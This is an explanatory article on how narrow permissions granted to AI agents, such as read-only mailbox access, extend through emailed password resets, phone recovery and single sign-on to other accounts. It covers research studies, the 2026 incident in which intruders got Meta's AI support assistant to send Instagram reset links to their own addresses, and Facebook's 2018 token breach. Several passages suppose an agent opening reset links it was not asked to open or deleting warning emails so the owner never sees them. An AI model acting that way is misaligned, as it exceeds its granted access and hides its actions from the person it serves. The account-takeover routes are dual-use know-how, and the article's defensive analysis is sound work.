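# Transitive authority: how a narrow permission given to an AI agent reaches other systems

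## Permission, authority and how accounts depend on one another

Transitive authority is authority that a person or program gains in steps, when control of one thing gives control of the next. Since the 1960s, computer scientists have studied how access rights combine. The subject has become more important in practice with AI agents, which act through tools and accounts on someone's behalf. Users grant an agent permissions one at a time, but the accounts behind those permissions depend on one another.

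An assistant with read-only access to a mailbox cannot send or delete messages or change settings, but it can read password reset emails. Many websites let a user who has forgotten a password choose a new one through a link or code sent to the registered email address. If the assistant can also open web pages, it has what it needs to enter the user's other accounts. *Agentic Email* (2026), a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, raised this worry about people who let agents run their mail. It also described one user whose agent has read-only access and leaves its drafts in a plain text file for review. That agent has no internet connection, so it can see a reset link but cannot open it.

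### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral dissertation on how separately written programs can cooperate safely, distinguishes permission from authority, which makes the mailbox case easier to describe. A permission is an action that a system directly allows its holder to take. Authority is everything the holder can bring about, directly or through other programs that respond to it. In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a file. Another program, Bob, does not, but he has permission to send messages to Alice, and she writes any text he asks her to into the file. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. That authority depends on both permissions and on Alice's behaviour, so Bob would lose it if he could no longer message Alice, if she could no longer write to the file, or if she stopped writing what he asks.

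Miller and Shapiro had earlier given nearly the same definitions in *Paradigm Regained*, adapting them from Bishop and Snyder's work on how information moves through a system in law and in fact. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later restated them formally for a small programming language. In the mailbox case, a shop's website plays Alice's role. Only the shop can change the passwords on its accounts, and it changes a password for anyone who presents the code it emailed.

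Specialists still argue about the words "permission" and "authority". In a mailing-list thread that Nicol (2026) titled *Permity*, the computer scientist Alan Karp gave the example of a web server. Only the administrator and the server have permission to read the file that contains a home page, but the server shows its contents to anyone who requests the page. Visitors therefore have the authority to see the contents without permission to read the file, and a review of permissions alone would wrongly suggest that the file is a safe place for secrets. Karp added that someone's authority changes when the program they act through changes its behaviour, even if the permissions stay the same.

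In a hypothetical example, Ana and Ben each have an account at an online shop and an assistant that may read one mailbox and open web pages. Ana's shop resets her password for anyone who enters a code that it emails to that mailbox. Ben's shop accepts only a recovery code that he printed when he opened the account. The assistants have identical permissions, but only Ana's has authority over a shopping account. If Ben's shop began to email reset codes, his assistant would gain authority over his account without any change to its permissions, and Ben might never find out.

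The principle of least privilege, the most common advice in the field, tells engineers to give each program only the access its job requires. Miller observed that the principle is ambiguous between least permission and least authority, and that the difference is enormous. Read-only access to a mailbox is a narrow permission, but it may carry a great deal of authority. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) similarly argues that each of an agent's permissions in a chain can look harmless while the whole arrangement creates a risk that reviewing them one by one would miss. For example, an agent might have no access to sensitive data itself but be able to approve someone else's access. A holder's effective authority, or reach, is the full set of accounts and resources it can control from a given set of permissions.

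### How people and programs get into accounts

A credential is whatever a person or program presents to prove that it may enter, such as a password or a code from a phone. An account usually has more credentials than its owner thinks of. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets out rules for logins in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025). One chapter, *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, lists eight kinds of secret, starting with the password.

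Another is the session secret, which the service gives the browser after a successful login, usually in a small file called a cookie. The service accepts this secret on later requests so that the user does not have to type the password again. The logged-in session lasts until it expires or someone ends it, and until then the service treats whoever operates the browser as the user.

Account recovery is how someone who cannot log in regains an account. Services need it because people forget passwords and lose, break or sell the devices that hold their credentials, according to a guide from IDPro, an association for people who work on digital identity. NIST recognises four general methods: a code the user saved in advance, a code sent to a registered address, a code sent to a trusted contact, and a repeat of the original identity check. For an account with only the most basic level of login,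 one emailed code is enough.

NIST's rules forbid services to use email as the separate channel for confirming a login, because email may be vulnerable to interception and similar weaknesses. The rules exempt recovery codes from this ban, so email can still be used to regain access to an account. This dependence on email can also hurt account owners. IDPro notes that people who lose an email address can lose the accounts bound to it.

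Single sign-on (SSO) lets a user log in to one service with an account held at another, called the identity provider. The identity provider checks the user's credentials and confirms the user's identity to the other service, which may never receive a password. An account at an identity provider can give access to every service that accepts it, while an emailed reset link gives access to one account at a time.

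OAuth addresses a different need, which is to let an application act on a user's account when the user is not there to log in. Before OAuth, users gave the application their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most such connections follow, lists the problems with this. The application had to store the password, often in readable form, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could not revoke one application's access without changing the password for all of them, and a break-in at any one exposed everything the password protected.

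An OAuth grant is a user's approval that lets an application act on an account without its password. Hardt's example is a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in with a server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there, and the printing service never learns her password. (The standard itself reserves "authorization grant" for the credential that represents her approval.)

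A scope is a label for the actions a grant or token allows. Google, for example, has separate Gmail scopes for viewing messages and settings, for sending mail, for changing settings and filters, and for managing "who can manage your mail". Some scopes are narrower than ordinary read access. One lets an application see labels and headers but not message bodies, and another, for add-ons, covers messages only when the user interacts with the add-on. Other systems have much broader scopes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes a code-hosting access token whose single scope gives an agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and applies to every repository the user can access.

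An access token is a string of characters that represents a particular scope and a limited period of access. Once the user has approved the grant, the application presents the token with each request. When it expires, the application can use a longer-lived credential, called a refresh token, to obtain a new one without asking the user again. Under Hardt's standard, the new access token can have the same scope or a narrower one, but not a wider one.

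### Three levels of access to a mailbox

People say that an agent "has access to my email" in at least three different situations.

| Level | What the holder has | What it allows | What it does not allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading through a token | An access token with a read-only scope | Reading messages, including reset links and codes | Sending, deleting, changing settings or the password |
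| Holding a logged-in session | A browser in which the user is already logged in | Reading, sending and deleting mail; changing ordinary settings such as filters | Changes for which the service demands a credential again |
| Controlling the account | The password, any second credential and the security settings | Logging in anew, replacing the password and recovery addresses, shutting out the owner | Little or nothing within the account |

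A token that can only read email may be enough to take over a shop account, because the shop lets anyone who can read its reset message change the password. The user can revoke the token afterwards, but that does not restore a password that someone has already changed. A scope limited to labels and headers would hide the reset link in the message body, but it would also prevent the assistant from reading the mail. Some tokens grant more than read access, since Google's broader scopes cover sending mail and deciding who else may manage it.

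An agent that works in the user's own browser has access to the user's logged-in session. Besides sending and deleting mail, the agent can use that session to sign in to other services through single sign-on if the mail account is also an identity provider. A token for reading mail does not allow this, because it carries no proof of login that those services would accept.

The gap between a logged-in session and full control of an account varies by service. Before a provider adds a new credential to an account, NIST requires it to demand a login at the strongest level the account supports or the strongest level at which the new credential will work, whichever is lower. The provider must also notify the owner through a separate channel. So if an account is protected by a password and a security key, a session started with only the password would not be enough to add a second key. If a service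 let any logged-in user replace the password without a further check, there would be no gap between a session and full control.

Control of the account is also the hardest to take back. The owner can sign in to revoke a token or end a session, but someone who has replaced the password and recovery addresses has removed the owner's usual ways of signing in.

### What an agent could reach and what it would use

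What an assistant could reach depends on its permissions and on how other systems respond, and an investigator can study both without running the agent. Studying them doesn't show whether the assistant would open a reset link that its user had not asked for, which depends on the model's training, its instructions and the text it reads while working.

Miller's dissertation has a way to keep the two apart. A program's eventual authority, EA, is what it will actually be able to bring about. Nobody can calculate EA in general, because it depends on the behaviour of every program along the way. But one can calculate larger sets that are certain to contain it. The topology-based bound, TA, considers only which programs have permission to contact which, and assumes that all of them are hostile. The behaviour-based bound, BA, also takes into account what some of the programs are known to do. The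 three are nested:

EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

If an account lies outside TA or BA, the agent cannot reach it by the routes the analysis covers. If the account lies inside, the agent may be able to reach it. For Ana and Ben, a map showing only which shops send mail to which addresses puts both shop accounts within reach. Adding that Ben's shop never emails recovery codes rules his out. A chain of permissions shows where an effect might travel, but the programs along the chain determine whether it does. This is presumably why Miller, in the *Permity* thread, objected to colleagues who equate authority with reachability.

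An agent's good conduct is a much weaker reason to remove an account from the map than a shop's recovery rule, which is ordinary software and applies to every caller. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that instructions may steer an agent but do not by themselves create an enforceable limit. (It uses "effective authority" more narrowly, for what an agent may do under the rules in force at a given moment.) *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) likewise separates an agent's alignment with its user's intent from permissions, which the surrounding system can enforce. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, concludes that safety cannot rest on the model's alignment alone, partly because text that an agent reads can redirect it.

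Assuming the worst has drawbacks, though. Miller concedes that TA condemns many acceptable arrangements, and an assistant that could never reach anything of value would be of little use. *The Structure of Authority* (2005) explains that programs often receive too much authority because nobody knows how much a request will need until someone makes it, so developers grant enough for anything the program might be asked to do. An email assistant is an extreme case, since its user may ask for almost anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends assessing both what a system is permitted to do and what it can cause. For the mailbox assistant, that assessment has to begin with the accounts registered to the address. A good record of behaviour can lower the estimated likelihood of misuse, but it doesn't remove any of those accounts from the assistant's reach.

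## Account recovery through mailboxes, phones and support desks

Websites that reset passwords by email treat whoever receives the message as the account's owner. Many sites do the same with whoever has the owner's phone. When an owner has lost access to both, a support desk may decide whether to let them back in.

### How an emailed reset works

When someone asks for a reset, the site sends a link or short code, which works once and soon expires, to the email address on file. The site checks that the code matches the one it sent, and the email provider checks that whoever opens the mailbox has a valid password, session or token, but neither checks who the person is. The site assumes that only the account holder reads that mailbox. This assumption is wrong if Ana's assistant fetches a shop's reset code with its read-only token, yet both checks succeed and both systems work as designed.

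Li, Wang and Sun, in *Email as a Master Key*, a 2018 study of popular websites, describe recovery rules in a compact notation. A recovery primitive is one kind of evidence, such as access to the registered mailbox, access to a phone or the answer to a security question. A method, m, is a set of primitives that a person must supply together. A protocol, p, is the set of methods that a site offers, and any one of them is enough. Suppose a site accepts either an emailed code, or a texted code together with a security answer. Its protocol is:

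p = {{email}, {phone, security question}}

An agent can reset the password if H, the set of primitives it can supply, includes every primitive required by at least one method m in p (m ⊆ H). An agent with H = {email} can do so here, and the stricter second method doesn't prevent it. Each method a site adds gives a locked-out owner another way to regain access, but it can never reduce the number of people who could get in.

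A read-only token is enough to reset a password, but it limits what the assistant can hide. The assistant cannot delete the reset message or a later notice that the password has changed, so Ana may see them. An agent working in her logged-in session could delete both.

Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities*, opened accounts on 111 top-ranked websites between September 2024 and February 2025 and went through both the ordinary password change and the forgotten-password reset on each. Many of the sites did not notify the owner afterwards, so an unauthorised change could go unseen. Some used CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs. These get in the way of password managers and might also stop an AI agent, but they don't establish that a human visitor owns the account.

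Some services also email login codes, either in place of a password or as an extra check. Someone who reads the mailbox can use such a code without changing the password, so the owner's login keeps working and the only trace may be a message that looks routine.

### How many sites accept email alone

Li and colleagues examined the 500 websites with the most traffic according to Alexa, a ranking service, and could open accounts on 245 of them. The rest were mostly regional copies of sites already in the sample, sites without logins, sites in languages the researchers could not work in, and services that required a local phone number or a membership. Of the 245 sites, 239 offered account recovery, and the percentages below are shares of those 239.

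| Share | Sites | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 97.1% | 232 | Email plays some part in at least one recovery method |
| 89.1% | 213 | Email alone is enough to reset the password |
| 84.1% | 201 | Email alone is enough, and the username is the address itself or arrives by email |
| 81.1% | 194 | The same, and the site has no risk check that would stop an unfamiliar login |

The study's introduction and conclusion give another figure, 92.5%, for sites that rely on email to reset passwords. That would be about 221 sites, a count that does not appear in the tables. The 81.1% figure is the most useful for judging how much access a mailbox gives, because it estimates how often someone with only the mailbox could log in.

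The first drop comes from 12 of the 213 sites, where the user had chosen a username that never appeared in the mail. The second comes from risk checks, which compare a login with the user's habits and ask for more evidence if the device or location looks unusual. The researchers tested for these checks by logging in to every site daily for a week from one computer. Three weeks later, they tried to log in again while posing as a user in another country with a different browser and operating system. Only 14 of the 239 sites blocked them or asked for more proof.

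A risk check does not always help. One of the extra checks that Krause and colleagues looked for was a code sent by email, which does not stop someone who is already reading the mailbox.

For the 81.1% figure, Li and colleagues assumed that the account has no second factor, which is a credential required in addition to the password, such as a code from an app on the owner's phone. They found this option on 35 sites, always off by default, and cited an estimate that at most 6.4% of Google's users had turned it on in 2015. They also assumed that the intruder never guesses a username or a security answer, which makes the figure more conservative.

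Financial sites, by contrast, usually asked for several kinds of evidence together, and none accepted email alone. The sample included only six, though, because most online banks open accounts only for their own customers. Shops also differed in what an intruder could do after a reset. At the time, Amazon asked for the complete payment details again before sending goods to a new address, and Walmart and Gap asked for the card's security code. eBay let a user change the delivery address with no further check.

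The first round of this work was in 2017. Li, Chen and colleagues returned to the same sites in April 2019 for the extended version of the study, *Understanding Account Recovery in the Wild and its Security Implications*, and found that 198 of the 239 had not changed their recovery rules. Among the 36 that had changed their rules and still offered logins, 19 had added recovery methods and six had removed some. More sites accepted email alone than in 2017, partly because many had stopped also asking for a username.

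Later studies measured different things, so their results can't simply update the 81.1%. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of login and recovery by Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues, reports an earlier finding that about 42% of 208 popular sites supported multi-factor login in 2021 and about 22% seemed to use risk checks. That 22% is well above the 5.9% that Li and colleagues found, although the samples and tests differ. In November 2024, Blessing and colleagues checked 162 sites for passkeys, which are cryptographic logins that a user's device stores in place of a password. Seventeen sites supported them directly, and another 70 accepted a login from a provider that did. A passkey protects the ordinary login, but it doesn't close an emailed recovery route if the site still offers one. In *The 2FA Illusion* (2025), Wang, Arora and Reiter studied passwords, second factors and resets together on 50 major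 websites because the combinations are hard to follow.

Password managers and encrypted storage services often hold data that only the user can decrypt, so the provider cannot restore it if the user forgets the password. Some of these services have therefore moved away from provider-run recovery. Blessing and colleagues found that 17 of 22 such services offered or required a recovery code that the user must keep, much as Ben's shop does in the earlier example.

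That protects Ben from his assistant, but he could lose the code. In a survey of 281 users of one encrypted email service, only 14.8% had saved their recovery code in more than one place, and about 12% believed the company could help if they lost it. Blessing and colleagues note that someone locked out of a password manager can often get back into the accounts it held by resetting them one by one through email or text messages.

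### When a second factor stops a reset

A second factor, such as a code from the owner's app, can still stop an intruder who has reset the password, because the site requires it at the next login. This protection fails if the mailbox also supplies the second factor, or if someone with access to the mailbox can have that factor removed.

For *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), Amft, Krause and colleagues first read the public help pages of 1,303 websites with multi-factor login. Email was an available second factor on 205 of them (15.7%). For users who had lost a second factor, 491 sites offered help from support staff, 451 offered backup codes, and 13 listed an ordinary password reset as a remedy. Another 321 published no information about this.

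The researchers then tested recovery on 71 sites. They opened accounts in August and September 2022, set up a second factor and waited a week. Then they tried to get in without the second factor or any backup codes. If the site had no automatic recovery procedure, they wrote to its support staff and said they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet.

The researchers regained 37 of the 71 accounts and lost 30, and four sites had not replied by the time they submitted the paper. For 26 of the 37, access to the registered mailbox was enough. Six of those 26 accounts used email as the second factor, so the figure overstates how often a site gave up a stronger one. Excluding those six, 20 of the 71 sites restored access to someone whose main evidence was a mailbox. The shares may not hold for the web as a whole, because the researchers picked 16 of the sites by hand for their unusual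 features.

The researchers recovered ten accounts after supplying facts such as the date the account was opened or their usual internet provider. Amft and colleagues point out that some of this information is public or easy to guess, and some is in the inbox. An old welcome message, for instance, may show when an account was opened. Read access to the inbox can therefore help with recovery questions that seem unrelated to email.

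The researchers had an advantage over an intruder because they already knew their passwords. Someone with only the mailbox would have to reset the password first and then ask the site to remove the second factor. Where a site allows both by email, someone with access to the mailbox can get past a login that seems to require two separate things. Many of the successful requests also involved several emails sent from the registered address. An assistant with a read-only token could open a confirmation link, but it would need permission to send mail to carry on that correspondence.

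### Phone numbers and expired domains

Phones were the second most common means of recovery in the study by Li and colleagues. Of the 239 sites, 46 used them and 40 accepted a phone alone. Email providers relied on phones more than other sites did, perhaps because they did not want to send users to a competitor's mailbox. Anyone who controls a user's phone number may therefore be able to get into the user's mailbox, and through it into other accounts.

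In a SIM swap, a phone company moves a number to another SIM card, the chip that ties the number to a handset. Anyone who persuades the company to move a number to their own card receives the owner's calls and text messages from then on. Kevin Lee, Ben Kaiser, Jonathan Mayer and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University tested this in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020). They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten with each of five US carriers, and phoned customer service to request a swap on each.

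All five carriers relied on identity questions that an outsider could get past. Callers generally needed only one right answer, even if they had failed other questions. The team also examined more than 140 websites that used phones for login or recovery, and found 17 on which a SIM swap alone was enough to take over an account. The danger is greatest when a site uses text messages both to reset the password and to deliver the login code, because whoever controls the phone number can do both. The experiment covered only prepaid accounts, and T-Mobile later told the researchers that it had stopped using call records to identify customers.

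Like the mailbox assistant, an AI agent that can read its user's text messages can get into the user's other accounts. It can reach every account that accepts a texted code alone, and it does not need a SIM swap to receive the code.

An email address on a personal domain can also pass to someone else. If the owner stops renewing the domain, another person can buy it and receive mail sent to the old address, including password resets. In 2022, someone bought the lapsed domain of a user of PyPI, the public repository from which Python programmers download software packages, and used it to take over the user's account.

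*Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes how PyPI now checks regularly whether the domains in its users' email addresses have begun to expire. If one has, PyPI stops treating the address as verified and no longer sends password resets to it. Between early June and mid-August 2025, it withdrew verification from more than 1,800 addresses. Accounts used since the start of 2024 also need a second factor, so control of a lapsed domain would not be enough to take one over. Older, dormant accounts do not have that protection.

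### The Instagram recovery incident

Support desks help people who cannot use the ordinary recovery routes. An owner who has lost a mailbox cannot confirm anything through it, so support staff must be able to accept other evidence or a new address. Anyone who persuades the staff to do this for them gains control of the account.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had been adding AI to account recovery for some time. In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), the company credited AI with making recovery faster and reported that the relative success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% that year in the United States and Canada. In March 2026, it began a wide release of an AI support assistant that could answer questions and take action for users, including resetting passwords (Meta, 2026). It had also started using the assistant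 to help people locked out of Facebook and Instagram, beginning with select cases in the same two countries.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that instructions for making the assistant reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts began to spread on Telegram on 31 May 2026. Intruders briefly put pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers also claimed to have taken some short account names, which they said could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

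Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, gives the company's explanation. The tool, called High Touch Support, let people locked out of Instagram ask for a password reset link by email. It should have refused any address that did not match the one on the account, but because of a bug it did not check this properly and sent the link to the new address. Press descriptions of the hackers' video mention a one-time code rather than a link, but in both versions the message went to an address the intruder had chosen.

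In an ordinary reset, the site sends the link to an address already in its records, and the security of the procedure depends on that. Here the intruders supplied the address, so opening the link proved only that they could read their own mail.

The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. They date the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, more than six weeks later. Meta counted users whose passwords had been reset through the tool, who had no second factor, and whose accounts an intruder had probably entered. It called its Nebraska figure of 37 an upper bound because some of those users may have been recovering their own accounts. SecurityWeek reported the same caveat about the total. The count excludes users whose passwords the intruders changed but whose second factor prevented the intruders from logging in.

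Meta said an intruder with a new password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. The hackers agreed that their method failed on accounts that had it. Krebs on Security judged that even a texted code, the weakest form Instagram offered, would probably have been enough. Instagram's risk checks apparently offered less protection. In a news report quoted in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026), the hacker allegedly disguised their location to avoid triggering the automated protections. Li and colleagues had left that kind of effort out of their basic estimate.

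Meta says that on the day it discovered the problem it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code and cancelled the outstanding reset links. It also made everyone who might have been affected pass a security check before using their account again. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that a spokesperson said on the Monday that the company had fixed the issue, but more users reported losing access on the Tuesday. It is unclear whether those users lost their accounts before or after the fix. Members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked.

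The damage may have extended beyond Instagram. Meta's letter lists "connected accounts and linked services" among the information that intruders could have seen. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) reported that the hackers could also take over linked accounts. Meta's wording does not establish that, because intruders could see that an account was linked without being able to use it.

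### Who or what failed at Instagram

Meta told regulators that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. Several critics disagreed for different reasons.

AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* attributes incidents of this kind to missing authorisation between the user, the agent and the software that carries out the agent's requests. On this view, the assistant could reasonably interpret a request to change an email address, but the change should not have taken effect until something had verified that the requester owned the account. The article illustrates this with its own simplified code, so it is evidence about a common design mistake, not about what Meta's engineers wrote.

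Meta and AI Village both place the fault in ordinary software that should have refused the request, although their language makes them sound further apart. They differ over what counts as the tool. The part that talks to users may well have done what its designers intended, but if the tool includes everything a user could set in motion by talking to it, then it gave strangers control of other people's accounts. In Miller's terms, asking for a reset link is a narrow permission, but the missing check gave anyone who could chat with the assistant authority over any Instagram account without a second factor.

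The software developer Willison (2026) argued that Meta should never have connected a support chatbot to a system that let someone complete the entire recovery process in one conversation. He thought the incident barely counted as an attack on the language model, since the hackers had simply asked for what they wanted.

Schneier, a security specialist, expected that Meta had blocked this particular tactic, but argued that there are many others and that nobody can block them as a class. He concluded that chatbots built on language models are not trustworthy enough for account recovery.

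On the published facts, the authorisation argument explains this incident better. Comparing two email addresses gives the same result however persuasive the request is, so a working check would have stopped every version of this attack. Schneier's objection is stronger against a system where the model itself judges whether someone has proved they own the account, for example by answering questions about it. Meta does not say in its letter which decisions, if any, it left to the model.

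A check outside the model can also be wrong. AI Village gives the example of a rule that verifies one account identifier while the software behind it acts on another. It also warns that if an agent can send confirmation requests for any account, strangers can flood an owner with genuine security emails and then pose as support staff. Before relaunching the tool, Meta promised to repair the address check and review similar recovery procedures across its platforms.

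### Human help desks

Human staff make comparable mistakes. In July 2025 Clorox, a US maker of household products, sued Cognizant, the contractor that ran its employee help desk. According to the complaint, an intruder phoned the desk in August 2023 and posed as a Clorox employee. Clorox alleges that the staff reset the employee's password and multi-factor login without verifying the caller's identity, which led to about $380 million in damage. Cognizant answered that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity.

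If Clorox's account is correct, the most important difference from the Instagram case is that Cognizant's staff could also reset the second factor, so it gave no protection against a caller they believed. Meta's tool could replace a password, but the second factor still kept intruders out. An owner who turns on a second factor usually can't tell whether a service's support can reset it.

Amft and colleagues found that sites handle such requests very differently. Sites restored four of the researchers' 71 accounts immediately, without asking any questions. For ten others, the site refused to restore access without the original second factor or the recovery method the researchers had set up. Some sites reasoned that they could safely return an account to the person asking because it had barely been used, while others argued that the owner of such an account would lose little by starting again.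 Two business services asked the account's owner to approve the request. The researchers were the only users of those accounts, so the approval message went to the mailbox they had used for the request, and they approved it themselves.

A fault in automated recovery is more uniform than a mistake by help desk staff. The Instagram system made the same error for whoever asked for more than six weeks, and one set of instructions worked for many intruders. An attacker who phones a help desk has to persuade whichever employee answers, and another employee might refuse. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security, nevertheless saw the two as alike, arguing that AI chatbots are as eager to help as human staff and as easy to trick. He expected many more such attacks as large platforms let chatbots handle recovery.

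Three of the sites that Amft and colleagues tested switched off the second factor after a wait of three to 14 days, during which they sent repeated warnings to the registered email address so that the real owner could object. An owner who checks their mail would have time to stop an intruder, even if an agent with read-only access had seen the warnings first. If the agent could also delete mail, or if the owner let it decide which messages deserved attention, the owner might never see the warnings.

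## Single sign-on and accounts that open other accounts

An intruder logged in at an identity provider can enter the connected services without taking over each account through a password reset.

### How a single sign-on login works

Many websites use OpenID Connect, a standard built on OAuth that lets a service learn who a user is. *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?* (Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when someone hijacks an identity-provider account and describes the most common form of login. For example, Ana might click "Sign in with Google" on a photo site.

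1. The photo site redirects her browser to Google with a request that identifies the site and lists the information it wants.
2. Google checks whether she is already logged in and asks for her credentials if she isn't. It also asks whether it may share her details with the site, unless she has agreed before. If she is logged in and has already agreed, Google may ask her nothing.
3. Google sends the browser back to the site with a one-time code.
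4. The site's server exchanges the code with Google for an access token and an ID token, which is a signed statement of who the user is.
5. The site finds the local account that matches the statement and starts its own session by setting its own cookie in her browser.

Until that cookie expires, the site has no need to contact Google again.

When Ana signs in to a photo site through Google, Google treats her logged-in session as proof that she is at the browser. The photo site never sees her password and trusts Google to have checked it. Ana depends on Google to vouch for her only when she is the one logging in, and on the photo site to match Google's statement to the right account. Someone who controls her Google account can obtain the same statements and use them to log in as her on every service that accepts them.

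A token that only allows reading mail doesn't normally give this access. According to Google's *OpenID Connect* documentation, an ID token names the one application it is meant for, while an access token lets an application use Google's own services within the scopes the user approved. Ana's mail assistant has only a Gmail access token. Neither the photo site nor Google accepts that token as a login, so the assistant can't get an ID token.

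### What a hijacked account could reach

Ghasemisharif and colleagues opened their own accounts on 29 popular websites and 66 iPhone apps that accepted Facebook logins. They then acted as an intruder who had the user's Facebook session cookie but not the password. On most of the services, they had the same access as the user. In the Uber app, they could see past rides, follow a trip in progress and tip the driver afterwards.

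A service can ask the identity provider to make the user log in again, which would stop an intruder who has the user's session but not the password. Only two of the 95 services consistently did this. A few others protected part of the account. Kayak, a travel site, showed the intruder the user's bookings but required the Facebook password to see payment details. The researchers were not surprised, since websites and app developers want logging in to be as easy as possible.

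They also ran an automated search of the million most popular websites. It worked on 912,206 of them and found that 57,555 of those, or 6.3%, offered single sign-on. The share was 10.8% among the top 100,000, where 7,287 sites accepted Facebook logins. These counts are probably too low because the search could miss unusual designs.

Some identity providers accept logins from other identity providers, so one hijacked account can lead to another that opens more services. Of the 65 providers in the study, 52% did this. Through them, a hijacked Facebook account could give access to another 226 sites in the top 100,000, an increase of only 3.1%. This access depends partly on whether users have linked their accounts in this way, which the study had no data on. A longer chain of accounts also makes it harder for the owner to work out where a break-in began.

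### How emailed recovery reaches the same services

Many services that accept single sign-on also let users log in with a password, which can usually be reset by email. Li and colleagues found that 136 of their 239 sites accepted at least one identity provider, most often Facebook (103 sites), Google (67) or Twitter (35). All but 26 of the 239 allowed a password reset with email alone, so at least 110 of the 136 offered both single sign-on and email reset.

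Sites differ in whether a password reset works on an account opened through single sign-on. Li and colleagues say that users of such accounts should recover access through the identity provider. But 27 of the 29 websites that Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested also supported passwords, and 25 of those made them optional. So Ana may have an account that she has only entered through Google but that would let her set a new password through an emailed link. Her mail assistant cannot use her Google login there, but it may be able to use the link if it can open web pages.

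Her mailbox may also be the recovery address for an account at another identity provider, such as Facebook. If an emailed code were enough to reset her Facebook password, an assistant that reads her Gmail could get into her Facebook account, and from there into the services she signs into with Facebook, even those that never send reset codes. A second factor on the Facebook account would normally prevent this, unless someone could remove it by email.

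### Why access continues after the owner recovers the account

The obvious remedy for a hijacked account is to change the password at the identity provider and log out everywhere. This ends the provider's sessions, but each connected service has started its own session, and the intruder may still have the cookie for it.

Ghasemisharif and colleagues tried every remedy they could find on all 95 services. They logged out of Facebook and of the service, changed both passwords, withdrew the service's permission to use the Facebook account and ended active sessions wherever they could, though only ten services had a way to do this. On 71 of the 95 services (74.7%), the user had no way to shut the intruder out.

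An intruder could also keep access to other sites after the user had recovered the Facebook account. On 22 of the 29 websites, the researchers could do this by changing the login details held by the site itself. They could also open accounts in the user's name at services the user had not yet joined, and wait for the user to sign up. A user who checked every account they had opened themselves would miss these.

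The intrusion was also hard to notice. A password reset stops the owner's old password from working, but an intruder using single sign-on doesn't have to change anything. None of the 95 services alerted users to other devices or sessions, and only ten let users see a list of them.

These results are from 2018, and individual services may have improved since. A later paper, *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws in Single Sign-On* (Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis), attributes such flaws to the difficulty of running local accounts and single sign-on side by side, rather than to the login protocols themselves. The 2018 paper proposed "single sign-off", in which the identity provider would tell every connected service to end the user's sessions.

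### Facebook's 2018 token breach

About a month after Ghasemisharif and colleagues presented their results, attackers began stealing login tokens from Facebook. The "View As" feature showed users how their profile looked to someone else, but its interaction with a new video uploader produced a token for that other person's account. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* describes these tokens as "fully permissioned". Facebook called them access tokens, but they kept people logged in, so they were closer to session secrets than to narrowly scoped tokens.

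According to Facebook's own report on the attack, *An Update on the Security Issue* (Rosen, 2018), the attackers started with accounts they already controlled and stole tokens from those users' friends, then from friends of friends, until they had tokens for about 400,000 people. They then used some of these people's friend lists to steal tokens for about 30 million.

The attackers could use each token to take over the account and potentially to enter any app that accepted Facebook logins. They are known only to have taken personal information. They took names and contact details from 15 million people, and from another 14 million they also took information such as birthdates, recent searches and the last ten places where the person had checked in. They took nothing from the remaining million. The Irish regulator counted about 29 million affected accounts, which matches the number from which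 the attackers took information.

Facebook's first estimate had been higher. On 28 September, *Security Update* (Rosen, 2018) reported almost 50 million affected accounts and said the company had reset their tokens and, as a precaution, those of another 40 million accounts.

*Facebook Login Update* (Rosen, 2018) reported on 2 October that Facebook had searched its logs for all the apps people had installed or logged in to during the attack and had found no evidence that the attackers entered any of them. IAPP's *Facebook breach may put other sites at risk* relayed a caveat from the New York Times that this finding covered only the 50 million accounts, not the other 40 million. On 12 October, Facebook stated without that qualification that the attack had not included third-party apps.

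This evidence comes from the company under investigation, but it is fairly good because a new single sign-on login passes through the identity provider and should appear in its logs. The breach exposed a very large number of connected accounts to intruders, but nobody has shown that the intruders entered them.

Facebook could withdraw all the stolen tokens at once, which it could not have done with 30 million stolen passwords for unrelated sites. Only connected apps that used Facebook's official software, or that regularly checked whether tokens were still valid, logged the affected users out automatically. For the other apps, Facebook had to build a tool so that developers could find those users themselves. The results from Ghasemisharif and colleagues suggest that many apps needed this tool.

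The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024) fined Meta €251 million over the breach. The fine included €110 million for failing to limit the use of personal data by default, because the tokens gave much broader access than their purpose required. If the video uploader had produced a token that could only upload videos, the same bugs would have exposed far less data.

### When an email address changes hands

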